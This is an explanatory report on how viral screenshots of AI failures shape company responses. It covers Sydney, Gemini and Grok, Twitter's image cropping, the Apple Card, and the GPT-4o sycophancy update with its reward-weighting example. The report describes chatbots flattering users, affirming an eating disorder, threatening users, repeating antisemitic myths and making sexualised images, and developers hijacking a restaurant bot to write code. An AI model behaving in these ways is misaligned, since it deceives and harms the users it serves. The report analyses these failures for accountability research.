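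### When a company calls a screenshot fake

In spring 2026, posts on LinkedIn and other sites claimed that McDonald's customer service bot would debug code, so people could use it instead of paying for an AI subscription. A summary by Grok on X brought the claim 1.6 million views and stated as fact that users had tested the bot. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this, and that the company believed the screenshots and videos were fraudulent.

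Fast Company did not name the source, and McDonald's would prefer the story to be false. Still, the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof, so together they count as one piece of evidence. If a public chatbot wrote code for anyone who asked, people should soon have posted many different images of it doing so.

Chipotle's denial looks much less convincing. In March a LinkedIn post appeared to show the chain's bot, Pepper, answering coding questions. Nishant Hooda, who wrote the post, runs Docket, which sells tools for testing such bots, so he had a commercial interest in showing the failure. Chipotle's communications manager, Sally Evans, told the trade publication CIO that the viral post "was Photoshopped" and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could write code.

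But CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treated Hooda's post as genuine and reported that Chipotle had already fixed the problem. In June, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported that developers had discovered in March that Pepper could write code. According to the article, two of them then built software on top of it, and Chipotle changed the bot to stop this. The developers had reasons to exaggerate. One told Gizmodo that the project began as a joke, and *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quotes their announcement that the bot was "still live", which reads like an advert.

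Evans may have been right that someone had edited a particular image. But her broader claim that Pepper could not code is hard to reconcile with Chipotle having to block people from using it to code. Anyone who believed her in March would probably have dismissed a real fault as a hoax.

Forgeries make denials like this easier to believe. After a few obvious fakes, a company can call a genuine screenshot fake and many people will accept that. It can also dismiss a genuine output by saying that users provoked it. Reid wrote that some of the searches behind the bad overviews seemed aimed at producing errors, and she was probably right, since few people would sincerely ask how many rocks to eat. But the searches exposed an inability to recognise satire, which could affect sincere searches too. Google evidently agreed, because it changed how AI Overviews handled satire and advice from forums.

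### How many harms lie behind one post?

Suppose that a screenshot passes every check. To learn how common the harm is, a reader would have to work backwards from the number of viral posts to the number of harms, and a simple model shows how hard this is:

viral posts per day = N × h × n × s × v

Here N is the number of conversations a day and h is the share in which the harm occurs. Capture (n), posting (s) and spread (v) are the three steps that make up the harm's shareability. The table compares two harms from the same chatbot, and every input is invented.

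| | Insulting outburst | Bad advice that flatters the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversations a day (N)** | 100 million | 100 million |
| **Harm rate (h)** | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| **Harms a day (N × h)** | 10 | 1 million |
| **Share noticed (n)** | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| **Share posted (s)** | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| **Share that spreads (v)** | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| **Viral posts a day** | 0.045 | 0.001 |
| **Average wait for a viral post** | 22 days | 1,000 days |
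| **Chance of at least one in 30 days** | 74% | 3% |

The last row is 1 − e^(−30r), where r is the number of viral posts a day. For the outburst, 30r is 1.35 and e^(−1.35) is about 0.26, so the result is about 74%. In a typical month the public would hear about the insults but not about the flattering advice, even though the advice was 100,000 times as common.

Working backwards from viral outbursts to the harm rate is worse. If an outsider sees exactly one outburst in 30 days and knows that N is 100 million and the shareability is 0.0045, the best estimate of the harm rate is 1 in 13.5 million. With only one event, the usual 95% range for the rate runs from about 1 in 530 million to 1 in 2.4 million. In practice, nobody outside the company knows the shareability, and a guess that is ten times too high makes the estimated harm rate ten times too low.

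A month without a viral outburst is also hard to interpret. If the company did nothing about the outbursts, there would still be a 26% chance that none went viral in a given month. If it made them ten times rarer, the chance would rise to 87%. A quiet month after a promised repair is therefore only weak evidence that the repair worked.

The 30-day formula assumes that viral posts arise independently, but real failures are often connected. One faulty change to Grok's instructions in May 2025 produced many strange replies within hours. After a post goes viral, people also look for more examples, so they notice and post a larger share of the failures and provoke some new ones. The tenth viral screenshot in a week therefore adds much less information than the first.

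### Measuring AI Overviews

Reid's reply in 2024 did include a rate. Google had found violations of its content policy on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. The policy covers potentially harmful or obscene content, so a wrong date or a misquoted law presumably would not count. Because the rate is based on unique queries, an error on a very popular search may also count no more than an error on a search that one person made.

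Nearly two years later, the AI company Oumi measured something closer to ordinary accuracy at the request of the *New York Times*. It ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI compiled. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved the feature to a newer model.

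Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that only 39% of the 1,609 overviews from the newer version that Oumi could assess were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. In a smaller comparison of 158 questions, the newer model was right more often than the older one (94% against 89%) but less often fully supported (38% against 52%). An overview that isn't fully supported may still be correct, since it may add a true detail that its sources don't contain, but readers can't confirm that detail by checking those sources.

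Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't represent what people search for. Webb answered the first objection by noting that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version of the questions are within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA scores. The second objection is fair, so 9% is not the error rate for everyday searches. The figure also calls for caution because Oumi used AI models as judges, including one of its own, checked only small samples by hand, and sells tools for building such models.

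Google's rate of violations and Oumi's rate of wrong answers differ by a factor of more than 600,000, but both can be right because they measure different things. The viral screenshots of 2024 mostly showed bizarre or dangerous answers, and those of May 2026 were about spelling. A plausible claim that lacks support is much harder to turn into a joke, though this problem was far more common in Oumi's test than wrong answers were.

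### Twitter's cropping, measured

Users' tests of Twitter's photo cropping in 2020, such as the one with Obama and McConnell, made the software look as if it always chose the white face. Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, later measured how strong the preference was in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They collected 4,073 photographs of celebrities and compared four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they placed a random photograph from each side by side and recorded which person the software centred the crop on. They did this 10,000 times per pair, which gave a margin of error of one percentage point.

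The preference for white faces was real but fairly small. The software also preferred women to men, and more strongly, which the best-known posts had not shown. When a white woman appeared beside a Black man, it chose her 63.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference.

The viral tests exaggerated the preference because of how the software worked. It gave every point in a picture a score for how likely people were to look there, then cropped around the highest point. A face that scored slightly above another got the whole crop, so each picture showed a total preference even where the scores were nearly equal. The same picture also always produced the same crop, so thousands of people could repeat a test on one photograph without learning anything new.

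One Twitter user, seeing that more pictures were needed, ran 92 trials with a standard set of faces, and the software favoured Black faces over white ones. The margin of error was about ten percentage points either way, so the test was too small to detect a modest preference. Yee and colleagues suggest that the result may also have differed from the one for celebrity photographs because the standard faces were on a white background, whereas most of the celebrity photographs had dark ones, and the software seemed to favour high contrast. When they scored each photograph separately instead of side by side, the preference among men reversed in favour of Black men, and the preference for white women over Black women shrank. They call the contrast explanation speculative. If it is right, the software had no fixed preference for white faces, though its effect on the celebrity photographs was still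 unequal.

Users had also complained that the software cropped to women's bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of each gender and found that the software cropped away from the head in no more than three of each 100. These crops centred on things like the number on a sports shirt, and the pattern was the same for men and women. They describe the check as preliminary and point out that a crop to a woman's body can still demean her, whatever caused it.

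The study's celebrities were mostly American or Western, its racial categories were crude, and its researchers worked for the company whose product they were testing. It measured which of two people the software selected when it had to pick one, so it remained unknown how many Twitter users had a friend cropped out of a photograph. Yee and colleagues still recommended dropping the software, because even a perfectly balanced version would take the cropping decision away from the person who posted the picture.

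### Apple Card, measured

Hansson's complaint that his Apple Card limit was 20 times his wife's led the New York State Department of Financial Services to investigate. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), investigators reviewed thousands of pages of records from Apple and Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the limits, and interviewed people who had complained. They also analyzed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering every application from the card's launch in August 2019 to the first complaints in November. For this they used regression, a statistical method that can compare applicants while holding other factors constant.

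The investigators did not dispute that the couples had received very different limits. Goldman Sachs raised the limits of Hansson's wife and Wozniak's wife to match their husbands' within days. The investigators also confirmed that the service was poor. Staff could not explain decisions, and customers had to wait six months to appeal a limit, a rule the bank dropped after the publicity.

The regulator found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and did not find that the bank treated women worse because of their sex. Many complainants believed that spouses who share their finances should get the same credit limit, but lenders assess each person's own record. One spouse might be the only one named on the mortgage, or might hold several cards when the other had one. The bank could point to lawful reasons of this kind for each person who complained to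 the regulator. Hansson's tweets were therefore good evidence of a large gap in credit limits but poor evidence of its cause.

Outsiders can't check the regression because the published report gives its conclusion without the equation or the estimates. The analysis also tested whether the bank had broken the law, which is a narrower question than whether women received lower limits on average. If women tend to have shorter credit histories because mortgages and older accounts are in their husbands' names, comparing men and women with equivalent histories will not reveal the resulting disadvantage. The regulator also warned that credit scores can carry past discrimination forward even when a lender obeys the law.

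Nearly all the people who complained to the regulator did so because their past credit applications had led them to expect better. Someone whom banks had refused for years would have been less surprised by a low limit, and so less likely to complain.

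## Do viral failures change what AI developers work on?

Goldman Sachs acted quickly on Hansson's tweets about his wife's Apple Card limit, even though his explanation for the limit was probably wrong. Some people worry that a company that responds to whoever embarrasses it most may neglect harms that get little publicity.

The worry is that companies put effort into outputs that have embarrassed them, and that other safety work suffers as a result. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim, but the second is much harder to test because it depends on what the same engineers would otherwise have done.

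### Why an embarrassing output jumps the queue

Viral failures reach the people who set priorities. Sundar Pichai addressed Google's staff about Gemini's images, and Elon Musk said he spent hours on Grok's system prompt. Neither would normally hear about a chatbot that misquotes tenancy law. Regulators also notice, as they did with the Apple Card, and a company has to answer them even if it would rather wait for the story to pass.

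Investors also put pressure on AI developers. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. If so, an undisclosed kind of failure costs shareholders more, which gives executives a reason to deal with it quickly and in public.

Many viral faults are also easy to work on. Engineers can edit a prompt or switch off a feature in an afternoon, then enter the original request again to see whether the bad output comes back. If some users are becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, engineers have a much harder time knowing what to change, and they might need months of data to learn whether a change helped. A manager who has to show progress quickly is likely to choose the viral fault, even if emotional dependence does more damage.

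In the week that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney was sending users hostile replies, Fortune (2023) reported that users were also finding wrong answers to financial calculations. Microsoft said it was addressing many of the concerns users had raised and had already updated the service several times. But its most visible measure, a cap on chat length, could not prevent calculation errors in the first reply.

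Emergency repairs may not take much time from other work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ten-person safety team works 2,200 days a year in total, and a viral failure occupies four of them for two weeks. That takes 40 working days, a little under 2% of the team's year, and six such failures would take about 11%. Viral attention would have a much larger effect if it led the company to hire different people or add a permanent test that every new model has to pass.

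### What the companies changed

A developer's response to a viral failure treats the instance if it stops the output that people complained about, and the cause if it also prevents related outputs that nobody has seen yet. The table sorts the main responses to the Sydney, Gemini and Grok episodes by type.

| Response | Example | What it changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cap on use** | Microsoft, February 2023 | How long a user could chat | The limit rose from five turns to 20 by the end of March |
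| **Feature withdrawn** | Google, February 2024 | Whether anyone could make pictures of people | The feature returned after about six months |
| **New model and new tests** | Google, August 2024 | The image generator and the tests Google ran on it | Paying users got the feature first |
| **Prompt restored** | xAI, May 2025 | The instruction behind the "white genocide" replies | Other instructions caused trouble in July |
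| **Closer supervision** | xAI, May 2025 | Who could edit the prompt and who watched the replies | The July update still ran for 16 hours |
| **Old code removed** | xAI, July 2025 | The route by which old instructions reached the model | Grok came last in tests on antisemitism that autumn |

The early restrictions left the faults in place. Microsoft's limit of 20 turns exceeded the 15 questions at which it had said trouble could begin, so the company must have either improved the model by then or accepted the risk. xAI restored an earlier version in May, as did OpenAI when it withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. A rollback returns a product to a state that users had tolerated, but it doesn't explain why the company released the bad version.

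Google's response to the Gemini pictures was the most thorough, since it replaced the image generator and improved its tests. But the fault came from Google's attempt to avoid a problem that newspapers had already publicised, the tendency of image generators to draw executives as white men. Publicity about the earlier problem had therefore helped to cause the fault that later publicity led Google to repair. A company that reacts to publicity in this way may correct the latest embarrassment without checking what else the correction will affect.

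Something similar may have happened at xAI. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* linked the July 2025 changes to Musk's vision of an "anti-woke" AI, and the new prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. If Musk was trying to remove a political slant he disliked, xAI's fix embarrassed him far more than the slant had.

### Grok after the repairs

Grok is the best test of whether viral attention leads to lasting repairs, because it failed repeatedly and xAI explained what it had done each time. According to The Decoder, in February 2025 the company blamed a former OpenAI employee for the instruction about Musk and Trump. In May it blamed an unauthorised change. Both explanations blamed one person's conduct, so the obvious remedy was to supervise staff more closely.

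xAI's promises in May of tighter reviews, published prompts and round-the-clock monitoring followed that logic. They might well have stopped another employee from slipping in an instruction about South Africa.

But in July xAI changed Grok on purpose and, by its own account, brought back the old instructions by accident. A review designed to catch rogue employees is unlikely to stop a change the company wants. Testing the new version on a few hostile threads before release would have been a better safeguard, and it would have worked no matter who made the mistake.

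The published prompts let reporters read the weekend's new instructions, including the one about the media. MS NOW describes a comparison by NBC News, which found that Grok criticised "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control of Hollywood before the update and repeated them afterwards. The published text omitted the three lines that xAI eventually blamed, so it helped only partly. Still, publishing the prompts made it easier to notice a change before anyone complained about it, which most responses to a viral failure don't do.

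After the "MechaHitler" posts, xAI removed the old code, reorganised the surrounding system and published the new prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). This went further than the May repair but still dealt with the text that reached the model, although Musk had said that part of the problem lay in the model itself.

Between August and October 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six models in more than 25,000 conversations covering 37 antisemitic, anti-Zionist or extremist narratives. The testers behaved like ordinary users and did not try to break the models' safeguards. Grok 4 scored lowest, with 21 out of 100, and failed almost completely when the material was an image, according to Punto Informatico's *Grok è il chatbot più antisemita*. The other scores were 31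 for Meta's Llama, 49 for Gemini, 50 for the Chinese model DeepSeek, 57 for ChatGPT and 80 for Claude, according to 24tv.ua's *Grok назвали найбільш антисемітським на ринку штучного інтелекту*.

Grok's low score suggests that xAI had not dealt with the weakness that made a few careless instructions so damaging, but it doesn't show that the July repair failed. The ADL measured how well each model recognised and rebutted such material, whereas in July Grok was producing it. There is no score from before July, and the ADL tested the model, not the account that replies to people on X. People also disagree about which anti-Zionist claims are antisemitic.

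Llama scored only ten points above Grok, but it had no episode as notorious as "MechaHitler", so anyone judging from viral posts would have placed the two much further apart. Later ADL research, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*, found that every widely used chatbot it tested was worse at rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English. Models learn from far less Persian text, which may explain much of the gap. The Sydney, Gemini and Grok scandals also all involved replies to English-speaking users, so developers faced little public pressure to fix the Persian answers.

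Then, in December 2025 and January 2026, Grok produced altered photographs of women and children. This shows that three rounds of bad publicity in one year had not made xAI cautious about a new feature with an obvious risk. It doesn't prove that the earlier repairs had failed, because this was a different fault.

Viral attention moves a company towards fixing problems only when its leaders dislike the attention, and Musk took a while to treat the Grok pictures as an embarrassment. On the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick and Bode describe him asking Grok to put his face on a picture of a man in a bikini and replying "perfect" to the result. When more reporters pointed out that users were making such pictures of children, he wrote that people who used Grok in that way would "suffer consequences".

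New Mexico sued Musk and xAI on 1 December 2026, alleging that Grok had created explicit images of children. The state alleges that managers dismissed or ignored repeated warnings from employees, testers and users that Grok tended to make such images, and that xAI tried to increase this tendency when it updated the model. A judge has yet to assess these claims, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Elon Musk y xAI por crear imágenes explícitas de niños* (2026). Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors that Grok had generated. If the state is right, xAI did not need viral posts to discover the problem, but it restricted the feature only after the pictures became a scandal.

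### Companies named in public

The best evidence that publicity changes AI products predates these chatbots. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They had sent the results to Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii in December 2017, two months before the public learned the companies' names. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

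All three named companies had released new versions by then, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Their error rates for darker-skinned women, the group with the worst results, had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, while their overall error rates had fallen by between 5.7 and 8.3 points. Among the companies that had not been named, Amazon's program got the gender of 31.4% of darker-skinned women wrong, and Kairos's program got 22.5% wrong. Neither made any mistakes with lighter-skinned men.

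The comparison between named and unnamed companies has two weaknesses. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving, and the companies were not chosen at random. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, so it is reasonable to believe that the test influenced them.

*Gender Shades* had advantages that most viral posts lack. It measured an error rate on a fixed set of faces, so anyone who repeated the test could see whether a repair had worked. It named several competitors, which gave each a reason not to be the last to improve. It gave the companies time to respond before publication. A screenshot of a rude chatbot has none of these features, so the study is much better evidence for publicising measurements than for screenshots.

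The second test also showed that a claim of success was misleading. IBM reported that its new program misclassified only 3.5% of darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini found that it misclassified 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which the program was at least 99% confident. Anyone who read only IBM's announcement would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Even a good repair can be narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition programs on a related task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the program. The result shows how much of a problem can remain after its best-known examples improve. It is not a criticism of the repairs, since most of these programs came from companies that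 *Gender Shades* had not named.

### Which failures get an answer

Most recorded AI failures get no official response. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The database's editors began marking official responses in 2023 and had marked 163 reports about 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues found that only five of these reports were proactive statements from the company or person responsible. The rest were mostly comments that reporters had requested, often blaming a supplier or the user, or reactions from victims, parents and politicians.

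The official statements included Microsoft's about Tay, Google's about Gemini's pictures and one from a company whose security robot had hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. According to Richards and colleagues, the organisations could hardly deny what had happened in each case. They judged the statements superficial because the companies promised to learn without explaining what they had learned. This is a little unfair to Google. Richards and colleagues quote its first post on X, but Raghavan's explanation two days later described two errors, and the company changed its tests.

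Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a marked response. Incidents with an unknown developer and deployer made up 9% of the database and 29% of those with a marked response. Most of these incidents were deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, video or audio), and the responses came from the people around the victims.

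The clearest example is a case at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where students passed around fake nude pictures of more than 30 girls. The database contains 21 responses to the case. Parents organised meetings, and one of the girls, who was 14, lobbied in Washington with her mother. The state promised new laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill on such images. The police had not recovered any of the pictures. Public pressure can therefore grow without a viral image if victims are able and willing to describe the harm publicly.

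Companies may also respond differently depending on who is harmed. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay harmed users, but began a formal investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues found no responses where a third party had deployed a big company's language model. These comparisons rest on a handful of cases, and where a volunteer database lists no response, the company may have fixed the fault quietly or made a statement that the editors didn't find.

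### What companies tell investors

A company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) come closer to showing which harms it expects to pay for than a public apology, which shows what it wants its users to hear. Listed companies must tell the SEC about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face legal liability for misleading disclosures. Allmendinger and colleagues used these filings to find out which AI harms companies treat as their own risks.

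The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Two AI models sorted the incidents and the risks described in the filings into the same 24 types of harm. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched a human's. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after the event, so they could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

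In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of social system harms, such as disinformation, surveillance, damage to the news media and concentration of power.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a student to die, a type of harm that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about. That month, changes to Google's search software also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, threatening their income, but Alphabet's filings contained no matching risk in either period. One screenshot is enough for anyone to understand Gemini's message, whereas the Turkish editors would have needed months of traffic figures to show what had happened to them.

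Companies might have matched more system failures just because they listed more technical risks. To test this, the researchers shuffled the types of harm among each company's incidents within a year and counted how many matched the company's earlier filings. They found that 54% of system failures would have matched by chance, compared with the 62% that did. For social harms, 29% would have matched by chance, but only 1% did. The gap also appeared within single companies. Alphabet, for example, had previously disclosed the risk type for 66% of its system failures and none of its social harms.

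The trend over time fits the worry about embarrassing outputs well. Before 2024, companies failed to disclose the risk behind 85% of what the study calls "representational harms", meaning toxic or discriminatory outputs that demean whole groups of people. Since then, the share has been only 3%. The share for social system harms barely moved, from 99% to 96%. Within a few years, companies came to recognise the kind of output that causes a scandal as a business risk, but not harm to society at large.

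Legal pressure is another possible explanation. Allmendinger and colleagues emphasise that a person who suffers discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain or sue, whereas damage to the news media affects everyone and gives hardly anyone a legal claim. New European and American rules also arrived around the same time, and the researchers cannot separate their effects from those of ChatGPT's release. Lawsuits and viral posts probably work together, since both need an identifiable victim.

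Even famous incidents seldom change the text of a filing. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to add wording specific to the incident, and companies reported only 33 of them. Filings also only indirectly reflect engineering work, because lawyers write them for investors. A company may have many staff working on a harm that it never mentions to the SEC. The study leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

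In its filings, Tesla discloses the risks of relying too much on its driver-assistance software, which causes crashes that lead to investigations and lawsuits. Alphabet, Meta and Snap leave out most of the equivalent risks from their chatbots.

### From viral posts to public policy

Gemini's pictures affected American policy long after Google had fixed the feature. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It doesn't name Gemini, but it describes a clearly similar case, in which an AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. The order directs federal agencies to buy a language model only if it follows the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

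The order doesn't mention that Grok had praised Hitler on X two weeks earlier. The president's political allies had been sharing Gemini's pictures for more than a year, while Grok's owner had presented it as an alternative to "woke" AI. The order's examples therefore reflect whose complaints reached the White House rather than how serious or recent each failure was. Any developer that wants to sell to the US government now has a commercial reason to work on political slant, which a few weeks of embarrassment in 2024 would not have given it.

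On 14 July 2025, six days after xAI switched Grok off on X, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI had won a similar one in June. Large contracts take months to arrange, so the department had probably chosen xAI before the scandal, but the scandal did not stop the announcement. A company has less to fear from a viral failure if it has a buyer who cares little about its public image.

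Not all state lawsuits over AI harms follow viral posts. In the week before New Mexico sued, Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's images, which were among the most visible AI harms ever recorded. But in October 2026 eight states, including Iowa and Nebraska, accused OpenAI of endangering children through ChatGPT and misleading their parents about its safety, according to *Mexico [sic] sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (Anews, 2026). Harm to a child over many private conversations is hard to show in a screenshot. State prosecutors can still pursue it because they can demand records that people on social media never see.

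### The dispute over priorities

Some researchers see public pressure as one of the few things that make companies act. Raji and Buolamwini's results support this for audits that name companies, and Li, Kingsley and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from tweets about four algorithm scandals. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute changes at listed companies to regulators, courts and the press. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident, Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook after a $650 million privacy settlement, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Viral posts can draw in regulators, courts and the press, but online mockery alone doesn't carry a regulator's power to take cars off the road.

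Richards and colleagues are more suspicious of what companies do under pressure. Microsoft's statement on Tay called Twitter the "logical place" to reach a massive group of users. Richards and colleagues think this quietly assumed a controversial idea, that experimenting on a huge audience was the natural next step. On this view, a public apology can protect the brand and prepare people for the next experiment, while the company learns little.

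Protecting the brand and protecting people often require the same work. A chatbot that stops producing slurs is better for its maker and for the people those slurs target. But the easiest way to end a scandal can leave the harm in place. xAI, for example, restricted image editing on X while the separate Grok app could reportedly still be used to undress people in images. Outsiders seldom know whether a harm continued out of public view, so they usually can't tell whether a repair only protected the brand.

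A third position is that embarrassing outputs deserve attention because they show how little control developers have. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made a case of this kind in a February 2023 LessWrong forum post, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. ("Misaligned" means that a system's behaviour departs from what its makers intended.) He was surprised that the model's fine-tuning, the extra training that shapes a chatbot's manner, appeared so poor. On this view, a company that can't stop its search engine from threatening users has little reason to be confident that a more capable system will behave.

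Grok's July episode fits this argument better than Sydney does, because by xAI's account three lines of old text were enough to override the values it had tried to give the model. But the argument is a reason to study these outputs, while companies usually respond by stopping them. Microsoft's cap on chat length, for example, ended the long conversations in which outsiders could have examined the problem. The argument is also of little use for harms that occur when a chatbot does exactly what its makers asked, such as being pleasant company for someone who talks to it six hours a day.

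These positions conflict mainly if safety budgets are fixed. If a scandal persuades executives to hire more people, the new staff may later work on harms that no screenshot shows. But if it only moves existing staff, they have less time for other work. Dave Willner guessed that Google's team lacked the resources to get Gemini's pictures right, which suggests that staff time was scarce there, but he was speaking from outside the company.

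The public does not know how the major AI laboratories divide their safety staff and money between kinds of harm. Total safety spending would not show this, because the same team might handle both slurs and emotional dependence. It would be more useful to pair viral faults with non-viral ones of similar severity and compare the time from first internal report to repair. Companies have the records to do this. If New Mexico obtains xAI's internal documents through its case, they may show what happened to warnings there before the public heard about them.

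## What happens to harms that build up slowly?

In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users so heavily that people posted screenshots to mock it, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company has described some of what its staff noticed before the problem became public.

The screenshots showed sycophancy at its most extreme. A milder and far more common fault is a chatbot taking the user's side slightly too often.

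### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updates models like GPT-4o, which was the model behind ChatGPT, partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings reflect qualities such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

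The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, so this signal probably pushed the model towards flattery. OpenAI believed that several changes, which had each looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

For example, suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the candid reply. If users' ratings make up 40% of the total, the candid reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. The flattering reply scores higher whenever users' ratings carry more than a third of the weight, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering chatbot. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

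Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and an A/B test of the new version with a small number of users, and the results of both looked good. Some expert testers who chatted with it said that it felt "slightly off", though several were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while".

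OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and later said this was "the wrong call". Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes a New York Times investigation, adds that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but was overruled because the test showed that users kept coming back.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

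Some of the worst examples came from users who were testing the chatbot. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote lines that celebrated hunger. The user had steered the conversation, as Ashley Beauchamp did with DPD's chatbot. But someone who really had an eating disorder could have typed the same words, so the example revealed a serious danger.

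We can't easily tell how much OpenAI learned from the posts. The company wrote that it spent two days watching early usage and "internal signals, including user feedback", and it didn't separate public posts from the rest. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first, shorter explanation, thanked everyone who had spoken up. The posts were not the earliest warning, because the testers had already felt that something was off. They probably mattered more as pressure. OpenAI had given more weight to a favourable A/B test than to the testers' vague feeling, but it couldn't use that test to answer public ridicule.

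Restoring the old version removed only the most obvious flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. ChatGPT was therefore already having these conversations weeks before the notorious update.

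### Ordinary flattery

A user who describes a quarrel with a friend can't look up who was right, so one sympathetic reply doesn't show whether the chatbot is being fair. To find out how often chatbots flatter people in ordinary use, researchers need something to compare the replies with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with human judgements and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often.

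One test by Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases. Reddit voters can misjudge a dispute, and Cheng and colleagues note that their human answers probably reflect American norms.

They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering model or one adjusted not to flatter. After eight rounds, those who had used the flattering model rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point.

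The same people trusted the flattering model more, rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. Harmed users in this experiment were therefore satisfied and had no reason to take a screenshot. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel, an omission that would be hard to spot in any single reply.

The experiment measured what people said they intended to do, not what they did, and it had no group that thought about the conflict without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group without a chatbot and got a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 participants decisions from economics and related fields, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Each participant said which way they were leaning, talked to a chatbot or did not, and then chose.

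The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning. Yet talking to it moved choices away from those leanings and brought the two sides 0.22 standard deviations closer. Conlon and Schwardmann think it offered enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

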